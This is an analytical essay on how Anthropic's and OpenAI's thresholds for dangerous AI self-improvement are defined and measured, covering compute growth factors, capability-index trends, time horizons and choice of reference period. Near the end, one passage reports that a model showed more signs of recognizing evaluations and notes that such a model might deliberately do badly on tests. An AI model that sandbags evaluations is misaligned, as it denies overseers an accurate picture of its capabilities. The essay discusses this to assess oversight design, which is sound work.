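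Gundlach and colleagues convert their 3,360-fold gain to 2.1-fold per year, which would lower Anthropic's threshold to about 700. This rate is not quite comparable with 2.8, because it spreads the gain over 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000-fold figure covers only 2014 to 2023. Over nine years, 3,360-fold growth would be about 2.5-fold per year. They also extrapolate very far, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. They did not test new training data or anything introduced after 2023.

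Their account would be a problem for an acceleration threshold even if the 2.8 were exactly right. If better designs save more compute at larger scales, measured efficiency rises whenever developers build larger models, even without new ideas from people or AI. A boom in data center construction could then speed up two of Anthropic's three factors. Conversely, an AI system that made researchers much more productive might raise efficiency less than expected if the supply of chips followed its previous trend.

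The growth factor also depends on which older design serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use a further improvement, mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows 63% per year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at twofold relative to ordinary transformers. With Anthropic's other two factors unchanged, the threshold is about 420 with LSTMs as the baseline and 160 with ordinary transformers.

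Large, rare innovations also make progress uneven from year to year. In the published version of their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to a 9.6-fold increase in compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. An innovation of that size in an otherwise average year would raise effective compute about 340-fold, equal to 1.6 years of average progress. At the top of the interval, growth would be about 1,220-fold, which is above Anthropic's rounded threshold of 1,000 and just below the exact 1,245. A single human discovery could therefore bring a year's growth close to the threshold, although developers would probably take more than a year to adopt it fully.

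### Post-training enhancements: 3 times a year

Anthropic gives no source, range or period for the factor of 3 for post-training. The study behind the factor of 2.8 deliberately excluded post-training, so only the 3 accounts for it in the calculation. Elsewhere in the October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and similar methods, which is why its testing schedule measured such work in months.

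The policy also defines effective compute by the performance of a *pretrained* model, before any post-training. The reference rate therefore includes post-training gains that the unit, as defined, does not measure. Under a strict reading of the definition, ordinary growth would be 4.2 × 2.8, or 11.8-fold per year, while the threshold would still be 1,245-fold. Progress would have to run at 2.9 times its usual speed to cross a threshold intended to detect a doubling.

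Leaving post-training out of the reference rate lowers the threshold to 11.76², or about 138. This works if the current rate leaves it out too. If the current rate still includes it, the threshold is far too easy to cross. Growth of 138 times is only 1.4 years of progress at the original rate of 35 times a year, so a 40% speedup would be enough.

Some evidence suggests that gains of roughly this size occur. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the shift from conventional models to reasoning models was equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. At 3-fold per year, a 10-fold gain would take about two years. However, the shift came after Anthropic's reference period ended in early 2024, so it can't show that gains averaged 3-fold per year over the six years before then.

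### How far each factor moves the threshold

Doubling any one factor quadruples the threshold. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the other two at Anthropic's values. The last column gives each threshold in years of progress at the original rate of 35.3-fold per year.

| Factor changed | New value | Growth per year | Threshold | Years at the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.3 | 1,245 | 2.0 |
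| Training compute, AlphaGo programs included | 3.3 | 27.7 | 770 | 1.9 |
| Training compute, low end of interval | 3.6 | 30.2 | 910 | 1.9 |
| Training compute, high end of interval | 4.9 | 41.2 | 1,690 | 2.1 |
| Training compute, later estimates | 5 | 42.0 | 1,760 | 2.1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, halving every 14 months | 1.8 | 22.8 | 520 | 1.8 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1 | 26.5 | 700 | 1.8 |
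| Algorithmic efficiency, halving every 5 months | 5.3 | 66.5 | 4,400 | 2.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, from the 2025 capability index | 6 | 75.6 | 5,700 | 2.4 |
| Post-training enhancements left out | 1 | 11.8 | 138 | 1.4 |
| Post-training enhancements, lower guess | 2 | 23.5 | 550 | 1.8 |
| Post-training enhancements, higher guess | 4 | 47.0 | 2,200 | 2.2 |

Raising the threshold from 520 to 4,400 increases the equivalent progress at the original rate only from 1.8 to 2.4 years. That is still a large difference for a rule whose required multiple is 2.

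The speedup needed to meet the threshold also depends on whether the rule is "two years of average progress" or "1,000-fold". If efficiency improves 5.3-fold per year, an ordinary year brings 66.5-fold growth, and progress has to run at 1.6 times its ordinary speed to reach 1,000-fold in a year. If efficiency improves 1.8-fold per year, it has to run at 2.2 times its ordinary speed. Anthropic's policy defined the threshold as two years of average progress and derived the 1,000 from a rough estimate, so the definition presumably takes priority over the number.

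The factors also determine how much AI would have to speed up research if training compute kept growing 4.2-fold per year. Better methods, including post-training, would have to supply 296-fold growth in a year instead of the usual 8.4-fold. That equals 2.7 years of ordinary improvement, close to the three years in Anthropic's round-number example. A lower threshold can be harder for automated research to reach. If both rates leave out post-training, the threshold falls to 138, but algorithmic efficiency alone would have to improve 33-fold in a year, which equals 3.4 years of its ordinary improvement.

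### Whether the factors can be multiplied

Multiplying the three factors is valid if each measures a separate gain and all three cover the same models and years. Anthropic's factors meet none of these conditions, and some of the resulting errors make the figure too high while others make it too low.

Ho and colleagues warn that the effects of better methods and greater training compute are hard to separate because developers introduced better methods and larger models at the same time. If some of the effect of compute was attributed to better methods, the product counts that effect twice. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this kind of bias could reduce the estimated progress by a factor of about ten. Spread over nine years, that correction would lower the annual factor from 2.8 to about 2.2 and the threshold to about 750.

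Gains from different improvements may also overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was about a third smaller than expected. Nobody has measured whether pretraining and post-training gains overlap in the same way. If they did, their combined gain would be about 4.2-fold instead of 8.4-fold (2.8 × 3), and the threshold would fall to about 310. The experiments used small models and different improvements, so this calculation only illustrates how much overlap could lower the threshold.

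The two factors also cover different years, with the 4.2 measured from 2018 to May 2024 and the 2.8 averaged over 2012 to 2023. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change at the start of 2017, they found markedly faster progress afterward, but they had little data from before 2017, and other cutoff years showed little difference. The right factor for 2018 to 2024 may therefore be higher than 2.8, which would raise the threshold.

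Finally, the 4.2 figure covers the largest AI models of every kind, while the 2.8 figure covers language models of many sizes. Using language models for both would be more consistent, but the result depends on which ones are included. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold per year between June 2017 and May 2024, which would raise the threshold to about 6,400. Much of that growth came from language models catching up with the largest systems in other areas of AI, which they had done by about mid-2020. From then on, the compute of the ten largest language models grew about 5-fold per year, which would put the threshold at about 1,760.

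## Choosing the past period, and how far it moves the threshold

The speed of AI progress has varied, so the meaning of "twice the past rate" depends on which years count as the past. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models gained about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 per year afterward. Doubling the earlier rate gives a threshold of about 17 points per year, barely above the pace since April 2024, while doubling the later rate gives about 31.

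### Rates before and after 2024

The figures of 8 and 15 come from Epoch AI's analysis of the best score on the index from December 2021 to December 2025. Of 149 models, 17 set a new record. Epoch fitted those records with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and the best fit put the breakpoint at April 8, 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

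The 90% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1. If the true ratio is 1.3, the pace must rise to about 1.5 times the recent one to reach twice the old rate. If it is 3.1, the recent pace is already well above twice the old rate. Epoch also did not test its two lines against a smooth exponential curve, which would have no break.

The best score on the index has reached 174, according to a dashboard by Globaia. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition. The best score has therefore risen by at least 18 points per year since GPT-5, even if no model reached 174 until December 2026. This is more than twice the rate before April 2024.

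In METR's January 2026 release, time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Twice the long-run rate would be a doubling every 98 days, so the trend since 2024 already exceeds that threshold. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, just too slow to meet it. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day or 109-day figure, and its March 2026 correction of a fitting mistake may have changed the exact numbers slightly.

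The 196-day figure also includes the fast years after 2024. The rate before 2024 was presumably slower, so twice that rate would be even easier to reach. But when Epoch AI fitted two lines to METR's older data, it found a break in October 2024 and a speedup of only 40%. By that estimate, twice the old rate is 1.4 times the recent one.

Growth in training compute did not speed up after GPT-4. Epoch's estimates imply that training compute grew 4.5-fold per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 3.9-fold per year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If GPT-5 is the endpoint instead, growth since GPT-4 was only 1.6-fold per year. These rates are rough, because Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, for example, ranges from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

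| Series | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Twice the earlier rate | As a multiple of the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's capability index | 8.3 points per year (December 2021 to April 2024) | 15.5 points per year (April 2024 to December 2025) | 16.7 points per year | 1.1 |
| Time horizon, METR's older tasks | Doubling in 196 days (since 2019) | Doubling in 109 days (since 2024) | Doubling in 98 days | 1.1 |
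| Time horizon, METR's newer tasks | Doubling in 196 days (since 2019) | Doubling in 89 days (since 2024) | Doubling in 98 days | 0.9 |
| Training compute, ending with Grok 4 | 4.5-fold per year (2020 to 2023) | 3.9-fold per year (2023 to 2025) | 20-fold per year | 2.2 |
| Training compute, ending with GPT-5 | 4.5-fold per year (2020 to 2023) | 1.6-fold per year (2023 to 2025) | 20-fold per year | 6.3 |

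If a developer measured progress by the index or by time horizons and compared it with the years before 2024, ordinary progress would therefore meet or nearly meet its threshold. If the threshold were instead five times the earlier rate, it would be about 42 points per year on the index, or 2.7 times the recent trend.

### What changed in 2024

The usual explanation for the speedup is the arrival of reasoning models, along with more reinforcement learning in training and more computation per answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI cautions that these changes came within a few months of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects.

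Epoch tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later scores. On the capability index, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, a pair of independent lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the size of the speedup remains uncertain.

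A jump can look like a change in speed. Suppose an index rises by 8 points per year and a new method adds another 8 points at once. Over a two-year window that contains the jump, the average is 12 points per year, which looks like a 50% speedup even though the underlying pace didn't change. A jump may also explain why Epoch's first analysis dated the break to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Two connected lines cannot represent a jump, so the steeper line has to start early to make up the difference.

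AI systems doing AI research probably did not cause the 2024 speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the use of coding agents at the company to 2025–2026. From 2023 to 2025, employees used chatbots for tasks such as writing short pieces of code, which they copied over by hand. In a forum comment, Popst argues that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much.

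Popst also suggests that the speedup may be temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. This is plausible for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3 used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total compute of a training run by only 1.8, but the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 5.5. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, progress is fast while reinforcement learning uses a small share of training compute and slows once it uses most of it.

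The speedup also reached companies at different times. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that the 2024 break was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024 but show a similar one, also about twofold, in late 2025.

Epoch's scores support the first part of this. OpenAI's best score rose by only 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and by nearly 24 points in the 19 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's rose at about 11.6 points per year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and at 13.5 per year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, a much smaller acceleration than OpenAI's. Anthropic's earlier rate is very uncertain because it rests on two models less than eight months apart.

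Part of the speedup in time horizons may come from the tasks used to measure them. Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The best models' time horizons rose through most of that range between March 2023 (GPT-4) and October 2024 (the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet). A trend that starts in January 2024 therefore includes about ten months in which longer horizons were unusually easy to reach.

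### How long the period should be

A single year is a poor reference period because new records arrive unevenly. The table shows how much the best score on Epoch's index rose in each calendar year, calculated from the release dates and scores in Epoch's data.

| Year | Best score at start | Best score at end | Gain | Twice the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109.0 | 118.6 | 9.6 | 19 |
| 2023 | 118.6 | 125.8 | 7.2 | 14 |
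| 2024 | 125.8 | 142.3 | 16.5 | 33 |
| 2025 | 142.3 | 154.0 | 11.7 | 23 |

Using 2024 as the reference year instead of 2023 more than doubles the threshold. OpenAI's framework uses 2024, although it counts model generations instead of points. GPT-4 still held the record when 2024 began, and OpenAI released the full o1 model two weeks before the year ended. If OpenAI had released o1 in January 2025, the gain for 2024 would have been only 10.6 points, and 2025 would have been the fastest of the four years.

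The choice of starting model can matter as much as the length of the period. OpenAI's best score rose by 10.4 points per year between InstructGPT, in January 2022, and GPT-4o, in May 2024. If the period starts seven weeks later, with GPT-3.5, the rate is only 4.5 points per year. Twice the past rate is therefore either 21 or 9 points per year, and OpenAI's pace after GPT-4o, about 15, exceeds only the lower figure.

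Time horizons have the same problem. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024, 135 days in 2025 up to August, and 210 days historically. Measuring from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, with a horizon of 8.6 minutes, to o1, with 39 minutes, reproduces the 185-day figure. Starting from the January 2024 version, which METR measured at 5.4 minutes, gives 114 days. The two versions' confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the difference between them may be just noise.

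Measurement error is a particular problem over a few months. At 15.5 points per year, the index rises by about 4 points in three months, or 8 if the rate has doubled. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.2 alone is 8 points wide. Some of that error affects neighboring models equally and cancels out in comparisons, but probably not all of it.

Ho and colleagues reported that, on simulated data, their method could reliably detect a twofold speedup within two to three months. This is probably optimistic because, as Epoch AI notes, the simulations had a single clear breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be more gradual. The estimate also assumes that the earlier trend is already known, and establishing that trend could take longer.

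The rate measured over a short period can also reflect a single unusual training run. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that a strong result on agentic tasks was one data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused it. If the company cannot repeat such an increase, progress cannot sustain that rate.

Longer periods reduce noise but can average together years with very different trends. From December 2021 to November 2025, the index rose by 11.4 points per year overall, but the trend was 8.3 points per year in the first part of the period and 15.5 in the second. Twice the overall average is 23 points per year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend but only 1.5 times the recent one.

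The same averaging can mislead forecasters. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from the 2019–2025 trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent trend was faster. In February a model reached an estimated 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, the horizon would reach 20 hours at the end of 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, and about 114 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

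A period of around two years on one side of a known break is probably the best compromise, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Epoch's interval for the slope before the break is 6 to 11 points per year, so twice the old rate could be between 12 and 22 points per year.

### Fixed and moving periods

A developer can fix the reference period, as Anthropic's earlier wording did with 2018–2024, or let it move forward, for example by always comparing with the previous two years.

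The main argument for a fixed period is that the reference rate from a moving one rises with every year of faster progress. Suppose the speed of progress grows by 40% each year. Compared with a fixed starting year, progress is 1.96 times as fast after two years and 5.4 times as fast after five, so it passes Anthropic's required multiple early in the third year and OpenAI's during the fifth. Compared with the average of the previous two years, it is always 1.6 times as fast, so a moving threshold of 2 would never be met, no matter how fast progress became.

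More generally, if speed grows by a factor *g* each year, its ratio to the average of the previous two years is 2 / (1/*g* + 1/*g*²). This ratio reaches 2 only when *g* is about 1.62, or 62% growth per year. With a one-year window, speed would have to double every year, and with a four-year window it would have to grow by 35% per year. A longer moving window is therefore better at detecting a gradual acceleration, but it includes older and less comparable years.

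The weakness of a fixed period is that progress can outpace it for reasons unrelated to automated research. This has largely happened to any period ending before April 2024. A rule that also requires AI to be the cause would still exclude the speedup from reasoning models, but the numerical test would no longer affect the result. The result would depend entirely on a judgment about causes, which is much harder to check than a slope.

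Fixed periods also become hard to measure. When METR introduced its new tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the software that lets them use tools. METR had to combine their old results with new results for later models. Epoch AI found only two usable data points for 2019–2020 and left those years out, so its index covers less than half of the period 2018–2024.

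The historical rate can change even if the years are fixed. METR's new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which changes any growth rate that starts or ends with them. A developer that wants a stable threshold has to recalculate the old rate whenever the test changes, or keep the old test and accept that newer models will eventually reach the maximum score.

A moving period avoids most of these problems. Its models are recent enough to run on the same tests, and it already includes the effect of reasoning models, so a further speedup is more likely to have a new cause. For example, METR found a twofold speedup at Anthropic, as summarized by Mowshowitz. METR's reference period began in March 2024, at about the time of Epoch's break, so the industry-wide change in 2024 cannot account for that doubling.

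Together, the two changes make Anthropic's progress about 2.3 times as fast as before 2024, using its own models' rates of 11.6 and 13.5 points per year for the 2024 change. Multiplying 2 by 1.85 gives 3.7, which is too high because the 1.85 describes the best model from any company, and Anthropic's own models sped up much less in 2024. As nostalgebraist puts it, each company had one doubling, at different times, and the frontier did not double twice.

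The same observation is a problem for the moving period. If Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, comparing Anthropic with its own recent past would count the delayed gain as a new acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to internal data, guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup. That guess counts against nostalgebraist's explanation. But METR also states that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

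A moving period will also eventually include years when AI was already speeding up research. The threshold then measures whether AI's contribution is growing quickly, not whether it is large. Anthropic's current rule avoids this by comparing with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly.

The choice of past period now affects how much evidence is needed to say that Anthropic has met its acceleration threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks it already has. That conclusion would need little evidence if the comparison were with the industry's rate before April 2024. If the comparison is with the rate since then, the conclusion depends on whether Anthropic's recent doubling is real, which is uncertain because the interval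 of 1.3 to 3 extends well below 2.

For a threshold written today, the best choice is probably a fixed period from April 2024 to about October 2025. It begins at the break Epoch found, so the reference rate already includes the faster pace that came with reasoning models. Most of it precedes the wide use of coding agents, and it includes enough models to measure the rate. A threshold of twice the reference rate would be about 31 points per year on the index. The main drawback is that the pace in this period may have depended on easy early gains from reinforcement learning. If those gains run out and the underlying rate falls back to 8 points per year, AI could double the speed of research progress and the index would still rise by only 16 points per year, about the same as in the reference period.

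## Counting in model generations: OpenAI's one-fifth rule

OpenAI counts progress in model generations, so its threshold contains no growth factor or index score. The threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or generational improvements, like the one from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace, such as four weeks per generation, must last for several months.

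This wording dates from April 2025 and still appears to be in force, although OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026. That September, OpenAI applied the 2025 definition of Critical capability in cybersecurity, and in November it rated new models on the same High and Critical levels.

### Four weeks times five

If four weeks is one-fifth of the old time, a generation used to take 20 weeks. Whether it did depends on which dates count. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 on December 5. It announced o3 on December 20 but did not release it until April 16, 2025.

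The last column of the table converts each reading into a speed on Epoch AI's capability index, on which o1-preview now scores 135.8 points, o1 142.7 and o3 147.1. The conversion assumes that the o3 OpenAI announced was as capable as the one it released.

| From | To | Time taken | One-fifth of it | Required speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | o3 announcement | 14 weeks | 20 days | 210 points per year |
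| Full o1 | o3 announcement | 2 weeks | 3 days | 530 points per year |
| Full o1 | o3 release | 19 weeks | 26 days | 61 points per year |
| o1-preview | o3 release | 31 weeks | 43 days | 95 points per year |

The best models have gained about 14 points per year since reasoning models arrived, so every reading requires a very large acceleration. But the readings range from a new generation every three days to one every six weeks.

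OpenAI probably had the 19 weeks between the two full releases in mind, since one-fifth of that is 3.8 weeks, which is close to four. It updated the framework the day before it released o3, so it knew the release date. But about four-fifths of those 19 weeks fell in 2025, and the rule refers to progress in 2024. The two readings that stay within 2024 both end with the o3 announcement, and neither gives a figure close to four weeks.

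Even the release date of o1 is debatable. Epoch dates the model to December 17, when developers gained access to it. Counting from then, OpenAI released o3 17 weeks later but announced it after only three days, one-fifth of which is about 14 hours.

"Wall-clock time" could also mean the time OpenAI took to develop a model, which it does not publish. Development time can be much longer than the gap between releases, because companies work on several models at once. If two teams each take 40 weeks to build a model and release them alternately, a new one arrives every 20 weeks. Adding a third team would cut the gap to about 13 weeks without anyone working faster.

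Another approach is to use the average pace of 2024 instead of o1 and o3's dates. The best score on the index rose by about 16.5 points that year, so a gain the size of o1 to o3 would have taken 14 weeks, and one-fifth of that is just under three weeks. But the pace changed during the year. Epoch AI puts progress at 6 points per year for non-reasoning models, which were the only kind until September 2024, and 14 for reasoning models. The same gain takes 38 weeks at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one. If nostalgebraist is right that the speedup in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, the company chose a year that makes its own threshold unusually hard to reach.

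### What makes two steps equivalent

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, four weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex. If every numbered release were a generation, this four-week gap would match the pace in OpenAI's example. But GPT-5.4 scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, while o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 and came 125 weeks later. If that gap counted as one generation, one-fifth of the time would be 25 weeks.

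The simplest test of equivalence is to require the same gain on an index. The next table applies this test to OpenAI's main releases, using Epoch's scores. The last column shows how long a gain of 4.4 points would take at each step's pace.

| Step | Time between releases | Gain in points | Time per 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | 19 weeks | 4.4 | 19 weeks |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 16 weeks | 2.9 | 24 weeks |
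| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 18 weeks | 3.3 | 24 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 12 weeks | 3.2 | 17 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 7 weeks | 2.2 | 14 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 weeks | 2.4 | 20 weeks |

The later steps are all smaller than the one from o1 to o3. From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, the score rose by 14 points in 64 weeks, or 4.4 points every 20 weeks. This is almost exactly the reference rate implied by OpenAI's four-week example. By this measure, OpenAI's released models had not sped up in those 15 months. Five times the reference rate would be about 57 points per year.

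The individual rows are noisy, because Epoch's 90% intervals for most of these models are 3 to 6 points wide. The gain from o1 to o3 is uncertain too. If the true gain was 3 points, OpenAI has since made an equivalent gain every 14 weeks, but if it was 6 points, every 27 weeks.

OpenAI's more expensive Pro models improved somewhat faster. From o3-pro in June 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, they gained 4.4 points every 14 weeks, which is 1.4 times the reference rate.

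Progress may have been much faster since July. The best score by any company's model on Globaia's dashboard is 174. If GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, scores no higher than that, OpenAI gained at most 13 points in the 19 weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. That is at most 4.4 points every six weeks or so, about three times the reference rate. However, the 174 and GPT-5.6 Sol's score may come from different versions of the index.

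This limit amounts to 36 points per year, well below every required speed in the table of dates. But if the 2024 rate was 6 points per year, the rate for non-reasoning models, then the required speed is five times that, or only 30. In that case OpenAI could already have reached it, although a model would also have to be the cause.

Time horizons are another way to test equivalence. METR estimated o1's horizon at 39 minutes and o3's, as reported in OpenAI's o3 system card, at about an hour and a half, or 2.3 times as long. METR updated its tasks between the two estimates, so the comparison is rough. A 2.3-fold increase takes 32 weeks if horizons double every 185 days, as ryan_greenblatt estimated for 2024, and 15 weeks if they double every 89 days, METR's later estimate for the period since 2024. One-fifth of that time is about six weeks at the first rate and three at the second.

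### What "several months" allows

At five times the 2024 rate, each month brings as much progress as five months did in 2024. OpenAI's models would make 30 months' worth of 2024 progress before the condition was met if "several months" means six, or 15 months' worth if it means three.

A new generation every four weeks would produce six and a half generations in six months. That would add about 29 points on the index, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

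This leaves out whatever happens while progress speeds up. Suppose the pace climbs from the 2024 rate to five times that rate over a year, growing by the same percentage each month. That year would bring two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate. After six more months at that pace, OpenAI would have made five years of progress in 18 months. If the pace instead leveled off at 4.5 times the 2024 rate, the speed test would never be met.

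The word "sustainably" is also ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI must have kept up the pace for several months, or that it must be able to keep it up. Under the second reading, OpenAI could declare the threshold crossed after one or two fast generations if it expected more. The term "lagging indicator" suggests that OpenAI intended the first reading.

Pauses, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity pause in August 2026, also complicate the count. If generations were arriving every four weeks, a full two-week stop would stretch one generation to six weeks, a pace of 3.3 times the reference rate. OpenAI does not specify whether the count would then restart. If it did, a pause to guard against one danger would delay the halt intended for another.

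### Is the rule too late, or too vague?

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years of effective progress could accumulate before the speed test is met, close to the 30 months above. It also objects that OpenAI judges its own compliance. In the system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, self-improvement was the only tracked category without any outside evaluators. The essay proposes replacing the rule with a limit on time horizon, checked by an independent body.

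The objection about lateness is strong, because under the speed test OpenAI would have to halt only after supervising several generations at the faster pace.

There is still a case for waiting, because a halt is expensive and a single quick release, such as GPT-5.4, is weak evidence of sustained acceleration. Requiring the faster pace to last several months also filters out one-off jumps from new methods.

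A speed test is also harder for a model to defeat than a skills test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being evaluated than it had found for GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly on it, but it would have much more trouble hiding that better models were arriving every four weeks.

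OpenAI also intends the High level as an earlier warning. Its framework calls for significant progress, by the time a model reaches that level, on the safety research, operations and security that Critical capability would require. But the only specific safeguards it lists for High self-improvement are security controls. For High cybersecurity capability, it also lists safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, against misaligned models.

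At five times the reference rate, the index would rise by about 14 points in three months, compared with about 3 points at the reference rate. That difference is much larger than the usual error in a model's score, so three months should be enough to rule out a fluke, provided that the benchmarks are hard enough to register the gain. Waiting six months would mostly add delay.

A true fivefold acceleration would be obvious in almost any unit, so the complaint that nobody can measure the threshold is only partly right. Two to four times the usual pace is harder to judge, because the result depends on which dates and which kind of step OpenAI chooses.

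OpenAI's own standards make this vagueness harder to defend. OpenAI tracks a category only if it can build or adopt tests for it, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". Yet the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations for Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity, while its only evaluation section for self-improvement covers High capability.

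### How close OpenAI thinks it is

OpenAI has not reported any model reaching Critical self-improvement. The first models it released under the 2025 framework, o3 and o4-mini, were below High in every category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) still placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High in self-improvement.

That changed in November, when OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. It described Astra as the first High model it was deploying *externally*, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier. Astra is one level below Critical, but this gives little indication of the distance to the one-fifth rule, because the High threshold does not involve the pace of progress.

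OpenAI's statements about its research suggest that full automation is still some way off. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how much work agents do, so it does not mean that model generations arrive three times as fast. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

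OpenAI has also begun to track a measure closer to what its threshold requires. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 card, includes the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index among its measures of research output. OpenAI could use that index to define a generation as a fixed number of points and publish how many weeks each generation takes.

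## Comparing with the past or with a world without AI help

OpenAI compares the present with 2024, and in February 2026 Anthropic also compared it with past years. In April Anthropic switched to the counterfactual rate, the speed of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. Since July it has required progress to be double both the past rate and the counterfactual rate. The two rates can differ widely, because progress without AI's help might have slowed as researchers used up the easy gains, or sped up as companies spent more. The same year of progress can therefore cross the threshold under one wording but not another.

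### Three wordings in five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic gave no figure for the rate of progress in those years and dropped the 35-fold annual growth figure from its 2024 policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective April 2, replaced those years with the counterfactual rate. It also added a separate way to meet the threshold, for models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

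Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, kept the counterfactual rate and added a historical one. The table compares the speed tests in the three versions.

| | February (3.0) | April (3.1) | July (3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress must be double | The rate of 2018–2024 | The counterfactual rate | Both the counterfactual rate and the fastest past rate over at least three model generations without significant AI help |
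| What Anthropic must determine | That a model could produce this speed | That it observes or expects this speed | Same as April |
| Part played by AI | The model does the compressing | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling | Same as April |
| If the trend continues | Not stated | It "could lead" to even greater acceleration | It "seems likely to lead" to even greater acceleration |

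Anthropic promises the same measures at the threshold in all three versions, so the rewordings changed only when those measures apply. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is planning a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development.

### Anthropic's reasons for the changes

Anthropic explained on its website that readers had found the February wording unclear. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant the first, which is harder to achieve.

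The website describes the April edits as minor and not significantly changing the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic calls the edits mostly clarifications, but adds that the one to this threshold "involves some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

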